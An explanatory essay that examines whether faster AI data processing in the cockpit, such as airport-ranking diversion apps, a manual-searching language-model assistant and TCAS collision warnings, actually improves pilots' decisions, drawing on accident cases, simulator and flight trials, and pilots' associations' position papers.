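# AI in the Cockpit: Does Faster Data Processing Lead to Better Pilot Decisions?

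## How pilots make decisions and what AI support changes

Artificial intelligence (AI) in the cockpit is software that gathers data on weather, airports, traffic and the aircraft itself and turns them into a warning, a shortlist of airports or a single suggested airport for the flight crew. It is a decision support system as long as the pilot makes the choice. It can read the weather reports for fifty airports in less time than a pilot takes to find one. Its developers argue that this speed helps crews make better decisions, above all in emergencies. Pilots' associations and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, reply that fast advice can overload crews or lead them to trust it too much. A third view is that AI should keep pilots informed before an emergency, not decide for them during one. All three views rest on assumptions about how crews make decisions now.

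### A diversion, step by step

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination. For decisions such as whether to divert, many airlines, especially in Europe, teach their crews a routine called FORDEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. It came out of a working group that Lufthansa set up in 1992 with psychologists from the German Aerospace Center. *FOR-DEC* (Hörmann, 1994), by one of those psychologists, presents it as a prescriptive model, which describes how crews should decide, not how they do.

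Suppose a passenger has a heart attack over Germany. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues mocked up a screen for this emergency to discuss with professional pilots. This section uses the illustrative figures from that screen.

| | Frankfurt | Hahn | Ramstein | Airfield "EDOG" | Schwäbisch Hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes until landing (limit 40) | 25 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 30 |
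| Visibility against the landing minimum | +200 m | +1,500 m | +1,000 m | −100 m | +2,000 m |
| Spare runway after stopping (at least 200 m) | 700 m | 400 m | 100 m | 400 m | 200 m |
| Crosswind in knots (limit 15) | 3 | 10 | 7 | 20 | 2 |
| Rescue helicopter | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

To establish the facts, the crew ask how ill the passenger is, where the aircraft is and how much fuel it has. Their options are the five airports. When they weigh the risks and benefits, they rule out EDOG, the nearest, because visibility is too low and the crosswind too strong. Schwäbisch Hall has the best weather but no helicopter. Frankfurt takes five minutes longer to reach than EDOG but meets every criterion.

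At this point in the routine, the crew pause. Soll, Proske and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams*, explain that the working group put the hyphen in "FOR-DEC" to make pilots ask whether they had missed anything essential. The crew commit to Frankfurt only after that check, then settle who flies, who talks to air traffic control and who briefs the cabin. They keep checking whether the plan still holds, which it might not with visibility just 200 metres above the minimum. Soll and colleagues also report that the hyphen has dropped out of everyday use, and they propose an exclamation mark to bring the pause back. The pause is meant to slow the decision, which matters when a developer offers to shorten the whole process.

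The crew of Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 never properly completed the options step. In July 2000 their landing gear would not retract after take-off from Crete, and the extra drag burned fuel far faster than planned. They chose to divert to Vienna and kept going even after the copilot's calculations showed less fuel than they had expected, passing airports where they could have landed. The engines stopped and the aircraft came down 600 metres short of the runway, causing only minor injuries.

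FORDEC is popular, but how much it helps is uncertain. When Soll and colleagues wrote, nobody had evaluated any such routine in real operations. They questioned 14 experienced pilots, all of whom had used it successfully, mostly in complex situations with time to spare. Several described cases where it hindered them. One pilot said that with a fire on board and a runway nearby, working through the steps only makes things worse.

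### Deciding by recognition

Experts in a hurry often act on the first option that seems workable, without comparing alternatives. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders, with 23 years' experience on average, about 156 points in difficult fires where more than one course of action was possible. They found signs that the commander had compared options side by side at fewer than 12% of those points. At more than 80%, the commander had recognised a familiar kind of fire and taken the action that goes with it. Klein and colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision. The expert thinks of one option, imagines carrying it out, and considers another only if the first doesn't seem to work. In a later account published by the USDA Forest Service, Klein recalled that the commanders denied making decisions at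 all, and that about 80% of the decisions had taken less than a minute.

A ranked list of airports would be of little use to pilots who worked this way, but most of those in the best test did not. *Pilots' Decision-Making under High Workload* (Gontar, Porstner and colleagues, 2015) tested 60 two-person airline crews in a simulator flight in which the nose gear jammed half-way and about 30 minutes of fuel remained. Only 34% of the main decisions, about which runway to use, were recognition-primed. Years of service made no measurable difference. The figure is probably low, since the researchers counted a crew as analytical if either pilot recalled comparing options. The airline had also trained all the pilots in FORDEC, and half an hour is long enough to use it.

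Instructors gave the crews who compared options better marks for planning and for reviewing their plans, but not for overall performance. Gontar and colleagues point out that instructors can't see a plan a pilot rehearses silently, so the marks may partly reflect how visible a crew's planning was.

Recognition can also fail badly. Flight Safety Australia's *Decisions, decisions* describes an experienced Boeing 737-400 crew who had smoke on the flight deck and a loss of engine power. They reasoned from earlier 737 models, which drew cabin air from the right engine, but the 737-400's ventilation worked differently. They switched off the healthy engine, and the damaged one happened to run more smoothly just afterwards, which seemed to confirm their decision.

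### Seconds, minutes and tens of minutes

How a crew can make a decision depends largely on how much time they have. A collision warning leaves them only seconds to respond. The equipment commands a climb or a descent, and pilots train to follow it immediately. Engineers did any weighing of options years earlier. Orasanu and Martin call a decision with a single prescribed response "rule-based" in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (1998).

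A crew usually has minutes to respond to an engine failure or a medical emergency. An engine failure starts with prescribed actions and then turns into what Orasanu and Martin call a choice decision, in which several options have real advantages and the crew must trade them off. Their example is choosing an alternative airport. If the destination is closed, the crew may have tens of minutes, limited by fuel, and can go through FORDEC in full and review it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight-crew human factors handbook* (2023), in its chapter on decisions, similarly divides decision-making into analytical, quicker and very fast (intuitive) types.

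In some emergencies, the crew have no ready option, however quickly data is processed. When birds knocked out both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 after take-off from LaGuardia, the captain landed on the Hudson River. Orasanu and Martin would call that a creative decision, because the crew have to invent the option.

Crews also misjudge how much time they have. The Hapag-Lloyd crew had plenty at first but ran out. Orasanu and Martin suggested that software might help by predicting when fuel or a battery will run out or when a storm will arrive, though they expected these predictions to be difficult.

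### Four meanings of "faster"

Claims about fast AI tend to confuse four things, and improving one may not improve any of the others. Computing speed is how quickly the software turns its inputs into an output. Freshness is how recent those inputs are. Decision time is how long the pilot takes to commit to a course of action once a problem is known. Decision quality is how good the choice was, given what the pilot could have known at the time.

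Weather radar shows that fast computing does not guarantee fresh data. Many light aircraft carry displays of NEXRAD, the American network of ground radars, whose scans a computer combines into a single picture. The pilots' organisation AOPA describes a flight that broke up in a developing rain shower, killing the pilot and four passengers. The last three images sent to the cockpit should have been marked as one minute old, but the weather in them was six, seven and almost eight minutes old. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers 20 nautical miles in eight minutes.

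The cause was the time stamp on the weather image. AVweb's *NTSB Warns Pilots* explains that the stamp shows when the computer assembled the image, which can be up to 20 minutes after the radars detected the rain. A faster processor in the cockpit would have displayed the same outdated image sooner. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, issued an alert about this in 2012 and revised it in 2015, but Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* found that pilots with these displays were still flying into thunderstorms.

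### Why quality is hard to score

Orasanu and Martin give two reasons why the quality of a decision can't be measured as directly as the time it takes. First, there is often no clear standard of correctness. One alternate airport may have the maintenance hangar, while another has better connections for passengers. Second, outcomes depend only loosely on decisions. Two crews can make the same judgement about landing through windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and only one may land safely.

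People, including pilots, judge decisions by their outcomes. In *All's Well That Ends Well?*, Paz Goncalves Martins, Köbrich and colleagues (2023) asked 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments to judge weather decisions by imaginary colleagues. In one of the four scenarios, described in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024), a crew lands in freezing rain without a report of how well aircraft are braking, and either stops safely or overruns the runway. When the flight ended well, the pilots rated the decision as better and less risky, and thought it more likely that they would have done the same. Pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command showed this bias, as did less experienced pilots. The study was an online survey about invented flights, so it can't show how strong the bias is in a real debriefing.

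Professional assessors in medicine have the same weakness. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors read case descriptions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the outcome, and marked the diagnostic decisions out of ten. The average mark was 6.26 when the case ended well and 5.25 when it ended badly, on a scale where five is a fail.

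Accident files alone are therefore poor evidence of decision quality. Orasanu and Martin examined cases from a set of 37 American accidents in which crew behaviour played a part. Investigators had found tactical decision errors in 25 of the 37. The common pattern was that crews continued with the original plan when conditions suggested changing it. But Orasanu and Martin concede that every flight in the set had ended badly, and that the files leave out crews who pressed on in the same way and landed safely.

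Their remedy is to judge the decision process by whether the crew considered the readily available options, took account of the constraints, and thought through the consequences. This works best where a rule prescribes the answer, less well for a choice among airports, and hardly at all for a river landing. By this standard, tests of AI support are better when they use scenarios with a range of acceptable answers agreed beforehand and judges who don't know how the flight ended.

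### What support can save, and what it costs

Between a storm and a turn away from it lies a chain. A radar measures the rain, a ground station processes the signal, and a data link carries the picture to the aircraft, where software filters it and puts it on a screen. Then a pilot has to notice it, work out what it means for this flight, check it against other evidence, choose, and act. Faster computing shortens the links that machines handle. It may lengthen the checking, because the pilot now has the software's output to verify as well as the weather. A simple account of decision time follows:

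**net saving = gathering time removed − checking time added**

Suppose a crew take 300 seconds to make a decision. They spend 60 gathering information and the other 240 understanding the problem, weighing the options, pausing and agreeing. Software that gathers the information instantly and needs no checking would cut the total to 240 seconds, a saving of 20%. Faster processing could not save any more, because the gathering time is already zero. If the crew spend 15 seconds checking the result, the saving falls to 45 seconds. If they spend 60 seconds checking, they save no time, and if they spend 90, they take 30 seconds longer than they would without the software.

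These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the share of time spent gathering data. If a crew spends 200 of the 300 seconds collecting weather and runway data, faster gathering can cut the decision time by at most two thirds. Pilots and industry experts told Zhang and colleagues that collecting the relevant information is an inefficient part of diversions, so the share may well be substantial. The calculation also assumes that the crew does one task at a time. If one pilot gathers data while the other does equally necessary work, saving a minute on gathering may shorten the decision by less than a minute.

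A crew that accepts the software's output without checking it keeps all the time saved, but the quality of the decision then depends on the quality of the software. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The crew can also use the saved minute to compare one more airport. The decision then takes as long as before but may be better, an improvement that measuring decision time alone would not show.

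Pilots can also gather information before a problem arises. Decision time begins when the problem is known, so a crew already familiar with the surrounding airports and their weather need less time to decide, however slow the computer is. They have better situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Continuous support aims to build this awareness by offering hints about surrounding options throughout normal flight, without giving a finished answer.

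The kinds of support differ in how much of FORDEC they take over. An alert supplies one fact, such as low fuel or a closed runway. A filtered display shows only the facts that matter at the moment. Ranking options also involves weighing their risks and benefits; the German Aerospace Center's diversion app, for example, orders airports by distance, fuel on arrival, stopping margin and crosswind. A recommendation gives a single answer, such as the airport to divert to, which the pilot accepts or rejects. Conversational assistants run on large language models, which are AI models trained on text that answer questions and can operate software tools. These assistants can provide any of these kinds of support, depending on what the pilot asks.

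Zhang and colleagues encountered the central trade-off while sketching their designs. Output that is closer to a ready-made decision saves the pilot more time when it is good, but makes it harder for the pilot to steer the system toward a more useful answer when it is not.

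## The case that faster processing improves decisions

An airliner keeps moving while its crew decide where to land, so the airports within reach change. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) bases its case for faster cockpit software on this problem. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, says that a crew can take up to 20 minutes to choose an alternate airport while the aircraft flies on at about 450 knots. By then the best airport may be out of reach, or a better one may have become available that the crew hasn't considered.

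### What twenty minutes cost

At 450 knots, an aircraft travels 150 nautical miles (about 280 kilometres) in 20 minutes.

How much that matters depends on the deadline. Suppose the crew must land within 40 minutes, the limit in the heart-attack example, and leave out wind, turns and the slower speed of the descent. At the start they can reach any airport within 300 nautical miles. If they fly straight on for *d* minutes while they deliberate, they can reach only what lies within the remaining 40 − *d* minutes of their new position. The area of that smaller circle shrinks with the square of the time left:

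**share of the original area still in reach = ((40 − d) / 40)²**

| Minutes of deliberation | Distance flown (nautical miles) | Share of the original area still in reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 90% |
| 5 | 37.5 | 77% |
| 10 | 75 | 56% |
| 20 | 150 | 25% |

On these assumptions, a crew who deliberate for 20 minutes lose three quarters of the area they could reach at the start. An airport behind them goes out of reach soonest. In the example, Frankfurt was 25 minutes away, which left 15 minutes to spare. If the aircraft were flying directly away from Frankfurt, each minute of deliberation would add a minute to the flight back, so the crew would have to decide within seven and a half minutes.

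This is the strongest form of the argument, but the same geometry also limits it. Deliberating doesn't delay a crew's arrival at an airport straight ahead, because they are flying towards it as they deliberate. With two hours to land instead of 40 minutes, 20 minutes of deliberation would still leave 69% of the area within reach. A crew can also slow down, or turn towards a likely airport while they talk.

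The 20-minute figure is less reliable than the arithmetic. It is a maximum, and Niermann and colleagues take it from an experiment with an unusual set-up. In *Simulator Study on a Spatially Separated Airline Crew*, Niedermeier, Papenfuß and Wies (2023) put one pilot in an Airbus A320 simulator and the other at a workplace outside it to study how separation affected their joint problem-solving. Two pilots sitting side by side would probably be quicker. Niermann and colleagues also don't divide the 20 minutes into gathering information and discussing it, so readers can't tell from their paper how much of that time software could save.

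### How EIAAA arrives at three airports

DLR's answer to the problem is EIAAA, a cockpit tablet app that takes data from some of the aircraft's systems and from the ground by data link. It evaluates 16 categories of information in real time, including runways, current and forecast weather, traffic, risks along the route, airline rules and passenger handling. It then shows the three highest-rated airports in green, yellow and pink. A ring around each one fills up as its rating rises, so the pilot can see whether the second choice is close to the first.

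The ratings depend on which of four modes the crew select:

- **Situational Awareness** runs in the background throughout the flight, with fairly even weights. Weather, the types of approach available and the capacity of the airport and its airspace count somewhat more than the rest.
- **Medical** puts flight time and weather first, and also counts the medical care at the airport and the drive to the hospital.
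- **Technical** is for a fault that rules out the destination but leaves the aircraft safe to fly for a while. It favours short flight times and suitable approaches, and checks how much runway there is beyond what the fault requires.
- **Land ASAP** looks for the quickest safe landing, with the most weight on weather at the time of landing, remaining flight time and approach procedures.

A weighted sum, the simplest rule of this kind, shows how changing the mode can change which airport ranks first. Take two invented airports, rated from 0 to 10 on flight time, approach, hospital and maintenance. Airport A gets 9, 5, 9 and 2, and Airport B gets 6, 9, 4 and 9. With equal weights, B wins by 7.0 to 6.25. If flight time and hospital each count for 40% and the other two for 10% each, A wins by 7.9 to 5.8. The data are the same in both cases, so whoever set the weights long before the flight made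 part of the decision.

Some requirements can't be traded off in this way. The app suggests only airports where the aircraft can land within the limits set by the manufacturer, regulator and airline. If no airport qualifies, it shows the ones with the lowest risk and warns the crew that landing there would exceed a limit. The pilots who helped develop the app also asked for weather forecasts up to the predicted landing time, so that a suggestion would still be valid on arrival.

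The crew can change the priorities, replace the third airport with one they choose and ask why it rates lower. They can also check the source and age of any item, which is sensible because outdated radar images have misled pilots of light aircraft.

DLR claims that the app makes decisions better as well as faster. Its follow-on project, which runs from 2025 to 2027, is meant to bring the system to market. On its *Hawkeye* page, DLR argues that crews under time pressure often choose a nearby or familiar airport when better ones exist, and that no human can compare many airports on many factors in real time. Hawkeye compares them continuously, on up to 15 factors each. DLR has also shown the system at an exhibition, promising "faster, better-informed decisions". If this is right, fast processing directly improves decision quality, because crews consider options they would otherwise have missed.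 That would meet one of Orasanu and Martin's tests of a good decision, whether the crew considered the options readily available to them.

A display that kept recalculating fuel and showed three airports within range might have helped the Hapag-Lloyd crew who ran out of fuel short of Vienna, because it would have shown them the options they flew past. But the copilot had already worked out that they had less fuel than expected, and they kept going. EIAAA also doesn't yet read faults from the aircraft automatically, so a crew in that position would have to make sure the system accounted for the extra drag.

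Niermann and colleagues observe that people favour airports ahead of them even when the best one lies behind, and that machines have no such bias. Yet the EIAAA app also gives priority to airports ahead. This makes physical sense because the aircraft is moving away from the others, but the developers also found that crews accept an airport ahead more readily, especially within about 30 degrees of their course. Because the app follows crews' preferences so closely, it will correct them less often.

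The app also ranks airports strictly, so an airport one point behind the leader is still second. The developers chose not to mark several airports as equally good, because pilots would then have to do a full analysis themselves. Most of the time saving comes from skipping that analysis, which is also when a crew would notice that the app had left something out.

### Finding the right page

Researchers at Stanford University are trying to reduce a different delay, the time spent searching manuals and checklists when a warning light comes on. Cassidy Beach's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* describes an iPad assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the aircraft's documents for relevant passages, then a large language model writes an answer from them. Marc Schlichting, one of the developers, says it returns guidance within seconds.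 *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, describes a related tool for a flight simulator that combines aircraft documents with live flight data and weather.

Mykel Kochenderfer, a pilot who leads the laboratory, argues that getting "the right information to the pilot as quickly as possible" should make flying much safer. He bases this on accident records, in which many mishaps still come from human error even though pilots train hard for emergencies.

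Whether faster processing improves pilots' decisions depends on the kind of error they make. Fast retrieval helps a crew who don't know what a warning means or can't find the procedure. It helps much less with the most common pattern Orasanu and Martin found in American accidents, in which crews continued with a plan when conditions no longer supported it. Those crews often had the relevant information but gave it too little weight.

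The argument also depends on the information being correct. Kochenderfer says his team worked extensively to reduce the risk of invented answers in Stanford's system. Other systems share this risk. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language models on aircraft emergency procedures, identifies skipped steps and conflicts between general knowledge and the particular aircraft's manual as unsolved problems.

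Stanford and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested the assistant in flight. Twenty-four pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two specially written scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The team wanted to measure workload, decision-making and how well the pilots diagnosed system failures that are hard to interpret. This is a much better design than asking pilots whether they like an app. It compares each pilot's performance with and without the assistant, so differences in skill between pilots largely cancel out. Practice could still favour whichever flight came second, unless the team varied the order. Test pilots are also not typical users.

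Beach reported that the analysis was still under way and a paper would follow. FlightGlobal gave the same account after the Air Force shared the story in January 2026. As of early December 2026, no paper with the results seems to have appeared. So far, the trial has shown that pilots can use such an assistant in a real cockpit, but not whether it helps them make better decisions.

### A command with seconds to spare

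When two aircraft are at risk of colliding, pilots already let a computer decide what to do. Airliners carry TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which sends a radio query to nearby aircraft about once a second. TCAS uses the replies from their transponders to calculate each aircraft's distance, altitude and closing speed. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before a collision. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each approach one another at 15 nautical miles a minute, so when they are ten nautical miles apart, they have 40 seconds.

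TCAS responds in two stages. A traffic advisory, typically 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, tells the crew where the other aircraft is and prepares them to act. If the danger remains, a resolution advisory follows at about 15 to 35 seconds and gives the crew a command, such as to climb or descend at a certain rate. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units first exchange messages so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

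Pilots train to begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds because the computer's command is calculated for that response time. A crew who stop to check the command use up that time. They also have little to check it with, since it is very hard to judge by eye whether a distant aircraft is slightly higher or lower. Meanwhile, the other crew are already manoeuvring on the assumption that both will comply.

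On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working two stations alone, noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Some seven seconds later, TCAS commanded them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending.

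The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS had commanded a climb, but the controller repeated his instruction to descend and the crew kept descending. The controller didn't know what TCAS had commanded, because the system did not send its commands to the ground. The two aircraft collided while both were descending, and all 71 people on board died.

Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, identified the immediate causes as the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow his instructions instead of TCAS's. They also blamed the international guidance on TCAS, which was incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual, which gave the controller's instructions more importance than the system's. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since made it explicit that pilots are to follow the resolution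 advisory even when a controller tells them the opposite. Engineers also revised TCAS so that it reverses its commands more reliably when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

Supporters of fast automation can fairly point out that the computer's advice was right. If both crews had followed it, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. But the Tupolev's crew had fast advice from two sources and no clear guidance on which to follow. Pilots choosing an alternate airport could easily face a milder version of this conflict if an app recommends one airport and a controller or the airline's operations staff suggest another.

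TCAS is also a poor model for a diversion assistant in other ways. It handles one narrow problem with a handful of possible commands, it measures the other aircraft every second, and the right command doesn't depend on access to hospitals or maintenance. Engineers can therefore test its rule for choosing a command against a huge number of encounters in advance and tell pilots to obey it, but no such rule exists for choosing whether to divert to Frankfurt or Hahn.

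### Thirty-five seconds over New York

US Airways Flight 1549 lies between these two kinds of problem. The crew had seconds to decide, as in a collision warning, but they had to choose a place to land. The aircraft hit a flock of geese after take-off from LaGuardia in January 2009 and lost almost all thrust in both engines. It climbed to about 3,060 feet, then began to descend. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, considered returning to LaGuardia or gliding to Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, but chose to land on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

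The NTSB had pilots try the alternatives in an Airbus simulator in Toulouse. The pilots knew in advance exactly what would happen, and in 15 usable runs they turned toward an airport immediately.

| Runway | Runs with an immediate turn | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 15 | 8 |

A real crew could not have turned that soon, so the investigators added a run with a 35-second delay to allow time to recognise how much thrust was lost and decide what to do. The pilot in that run tried for runway 13, the best of the three, and didn't reach it.

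A single failed run is weak evidence that the delay mattered, because two of the seven immediate attempts on the same runway also failed. The flight data are stronger evidence. Forty seconds after its highest point, the real aircraft was down to about 1,650 feet. At that rate, it lost roughly 1,200 feet in 35 seconds, about 40% of its peak height, although the crew exchanged part of that height for speed.

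A computer might have saved those seconds. Atkins (2010), in *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, fed the flight's recorded data into a planning program that her group had written several years before the accident. The program finds the runways within gliding range and ranks them by a weighted score. It then calculates the shortest path to the top-ranked runway, using only straight lines and turns of a fixed radius. If the path is too long for the available height, it tries the next runway. The whole process took less than a second on an ordinary computer.

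Atkins found that the aircraft could have reached LaGuardia if the turn began within about 16 seconds. Her estimate is cautious in that she counts the delay from the highest point of the flight, some seconds after the birds struck, and assumes no thrust, though a little remained. It is less cautious in assuming that the aircraft then follows the calculated path.

Sullenberger's account of his choice strongly supports the case for automation. He told investigators that a turn towards LaGuardia would have ruled out everything else, and that he "couldn't afford to be wrong". He could not calculate the glide in his head, so he took the option he was sure of. A reliable calculation of whether he could reach the runway would have given him information he lacked, and might have changed which decision was best.

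But the program can remove only part of the 35 seconds. The investigators counted those seconds from the loss of thrust, while Atkins counts her 16 from the highest point, a few seconds later. The crew would therefore have had to save somewhat less than 19 seconds to turn in time. A computer can't shorten the time they need to understand that both engines have failed, and they would also have had to read its plan and decide whether to trust it with everyone's lives. Even with no delay, seven of the 15 simulator runs failed, and a failed attempt would have ended in one of the most densely populated areas in the United States. CBS News, citing the investigation's documents, reported that an immediate return would have barely succeeded and that the river was the better choice in the circumstances. Landing there was a very good decision given what Sullenberger could have known at the time, though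 the program might have made a different decision reasonable.

The speed of the Stanford approach would have gained little in the same accident. The first officer had just finished his training on the aircraft and promptly found the checklist for a double engine failure. Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where a crew has far more time, and had not considered one for low altitude. The pilots never got beyond the first of the checklist's three parts. An assistant that searched the manuals in a second would have returned the same unsuitable checklist.

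### What the trials measured

Atkins's result comes from a program run on recorded data, without a pilot. Finding out whether crews decide better with such software requires trials with crews, and DLR has taken part in several.

The most complete account comes from NICo, DLR's project on a next-generation cockpit. In *DLR Project NICo*, González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues describe giving seven two-pilot crews the diversion app that ranks airports on four criteria, including fuel on arrival and crosswind. Shortly after take-off in an A320 simulator, the flaps stuck partly extended, so the aircraft burned more fuel and needed more runway. The weather was also bad at several airports.

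The app ranks the airports by a method called TOPSIS. It constructs an imaginary best airport from the best value on each criterion and an imaginary worst one from the worst values, then measures how far each real airport lies from both:

**score = distance from the worst ÷ (distance from the best + distance from the worst)**

An airport scores 1 if it is the best on every criterion and 0 if it is the worst on all of them. The four criteria counted equally unless the pilots changed the weights. The pilots valued being able to understand how the airports were ranked.

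Afterwards the participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that scores workload from 0 to 100 based on mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and other factors. The 12 who completed it averaged 7.41, which is very low. González Cabeza and colleagues conclude that the app lowers workload, but no crew flew the scenario without it. The malfunction wasn't urgent, and the score might have been just as low with paper charts. They compare their result with Niedermeier and colleagues' separated crews, who felt overwhelmed, but those crews had a different scenario as well as no app.

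The study also does not report how long the crews took or how good their choices were. DLR (2025) announced that 11 of the 14 pilots felt the app had helped them decide more quickly. This opinion is encouraging for the developers, but without a timed flight for comparison, the pilots could judge their speed only against their memory of other diversions, which are rare in most careers.

An earlier version of the app was tested in an online study, under conditions even less like a cockpit. In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz showed it by video conference to 14 pilots, who could not operate it themselves. The pilots rated most of its features well. The researchers suggest that future work measure how long pilots take. They also acknowledge a limit: they deliberately left out urgent failures, because a crew instructed to land as soon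 as possible would take the next suitable airport without making much use of the tool. EIAAA has a mode for that situation. If Paul and colleagues are right, the software helps least where its supporters say speed matters most, unless the answer is already on the screen when the emergency begins.

The EU-funded JARVIS project used the design that NICo lacked, in which 21 commercial pilots flew three situations in a DLR simulator, each once with and once without a digital assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing. The trial ran from late September to the end of October 2025. According to DLR's account, the assistant helped with air traffic control instructions on the ground and at take-off, decisions in cruise, and preparations for landing. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their strategic decisions, workload and situation awareness.

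This could show whether the assistant changed pilots' decisions. To show that it improved them, the researchers would also need a standard for judging the decisions, and DLR doesn't describe one. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the European Union's own account, also gives no results, because the team was still evaluating the data. The project has since produced validation reports, but CORDIS lists only their titles.

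DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) describes flight tests of an assistant from DARWIN, another European project. Four test pilots made four flights in a four-seat Pipistrel Panthera near Gorizia, Italy. They acted out emergencies in which a pilot became drowsy or collapsed, or a passenger fell ill. The assistant raised alerts, took over tasks and, in the collapse scenario, started an automatic landing. In the passenger emergencies, it could suggest a diversion or contact air traffic control.

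When a lone pilot collapses, an automatic landing is plainly better than none. This is a real advantage of automation, but the pilot is no longer making decisions, so it is little evidence of whether automation helps a conscious crew choose between airports. DLR's *DARWIN* summary claims that the four flights confirmed lower workload and better situation awareness, but it gives no figures, and so few flights could hardly establish either.

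| Trial | Pilots | Comparison without the assistant | What the researchers set out to record | Reported result for decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICo, simulator | 14 | no | workload, opinions of the app | none |
| Stanford and US Air Force, Learjet | 24 | yes | workload, decision-making, diagnosis | analysis under way at last report |
| JARVIS, simulator | 21 | yes | decisions, attention, workload, situation awareness | none in the DLR and CORDIS accounts |
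| DARWIN, light aircraft | 4 | none described | performance in normal flight and staged emergencies | none |

Only the Stanford and JARVIS teams set out to study decisions against a comparison, and neither has reported an improvement. NICo provides evidence of user approval and low workload, and DARWIN provides evidence that its system works in flight. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) did measure both the speed and quality of decisions, in a diversion experiment with 32 pilots, but it tested a different assistant from any of these.

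DLR plans a more direct test. Pilots will fly several scenarios in its simulator with and without Hawkeye, and then try the app on long-haul flights with European airlines. The simulator flights could finally measure how much time the app saves. If independent judges also rated the pilots' choices of airport, without knowing who had used the app, the flights could show whether saving time led to worse decisions.

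## The case for caution about fast advice

Pilots' associations and researchers who have interviewed pilots about diversions both reject decision time as the measure of good support, though neither group wants pilots to go back to collecting weather reports by hand. Even if DLR's simulator flights showed that crews with Hawkeye commit to an airport ten minutes sooner, the associations would object if the crew couldn't tell why the app preferred that airport. The researchers would object that the help came late, because a well-prepared crew does much of the deciding before anything goes wrong.

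### Options, never a fixed outcome

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) and the European Cockpit Association (ECA) set out their shared view in ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a position paper with no individual author. ECA and IFALPA published it on 12 December 2025, and it is the pilots' paper that de Vos (2026), in *AI Must Support, Not Replace*, reported on the following month. Their argument about advice in the cockpit has three premises and a conclusion:

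1. Flights run into situations that nobody foresaw. People cope with these better than software does, because they draw on their senses and experience and know what to look for.
2. Outside the conditions its engineers designed it for, an AI system may stop responding or invent a solution, without making this clear to the crew.
3. Pilots answer for the outcome, so they must have a matching degree of control over the system and understanding of it.
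4. Therefore AI should offer the pilot options and never a fixed outcome. It should show how it selected them and how confident it is in them, and the pilot must be free to choose none.

de Vos puts the first two points more sharply than the associations do: pilots interpret information in context, while AI may "fail silently". The legal basis for the third is in the European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, from August 2025. International rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the flight, and European rules allow that pilot to depart from procedures in an emergency.

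ECA and IFALPA report no experiments or accident data to support their premises, but the accidents already described support the first. Airbus had not foreseen a double engine failure at low altitude when it wrote the checklist that Flight 1549's crew used. Software other than language models can also fail silently. A program that ranks airports by a weighted sum will give every airport a score even if it has no data showing that the landing gear is stuck and the fuel estimate is wrong. The associations don't say how often such failures happen.

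The European Cockpit Association also cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a warning about automation that sidelines pilots' judgement. Software moved the aircraft's controls in those accidents, so they are better evidence for the pilot's right to override a system than for a ban on single recommendations.

The premise about responsibility is harder to assess. A pilot who obeys a TCAS command has no time to verify it and is still responsible for the aircraft. So a responsible person needs good grounds for trusting advice, but can have them without checking each piece on the spot. ECA and IFALPA come close to this view when they say that trust should result from certification, understanding and training. But engineers can't test diversion advice as thoroughly as TCAS, so the crew has to do more of the checking. This makes the associations' case stronger for diversion advice than for collision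 warnings.

Others in the industry would put less of the responsibility on the user. In *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, Berlenga (2025) surveyed 231 pilots and other aviation professionals for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In a scenario where a person works alongside AI, 34% placed responsibility first on the organisation that deploys the system and only 13% on the person using it. Many had reservations about AI, and 171 rejected at least one of the eight uses described in the survey. If the law moved in the same direction on responsibility, pilots would have a weaker claim to verify everything themselves. ECA and IFALPA see a danger in that, arguing that when liability is unclear, people may act to protect themselves instead of making the best decision.

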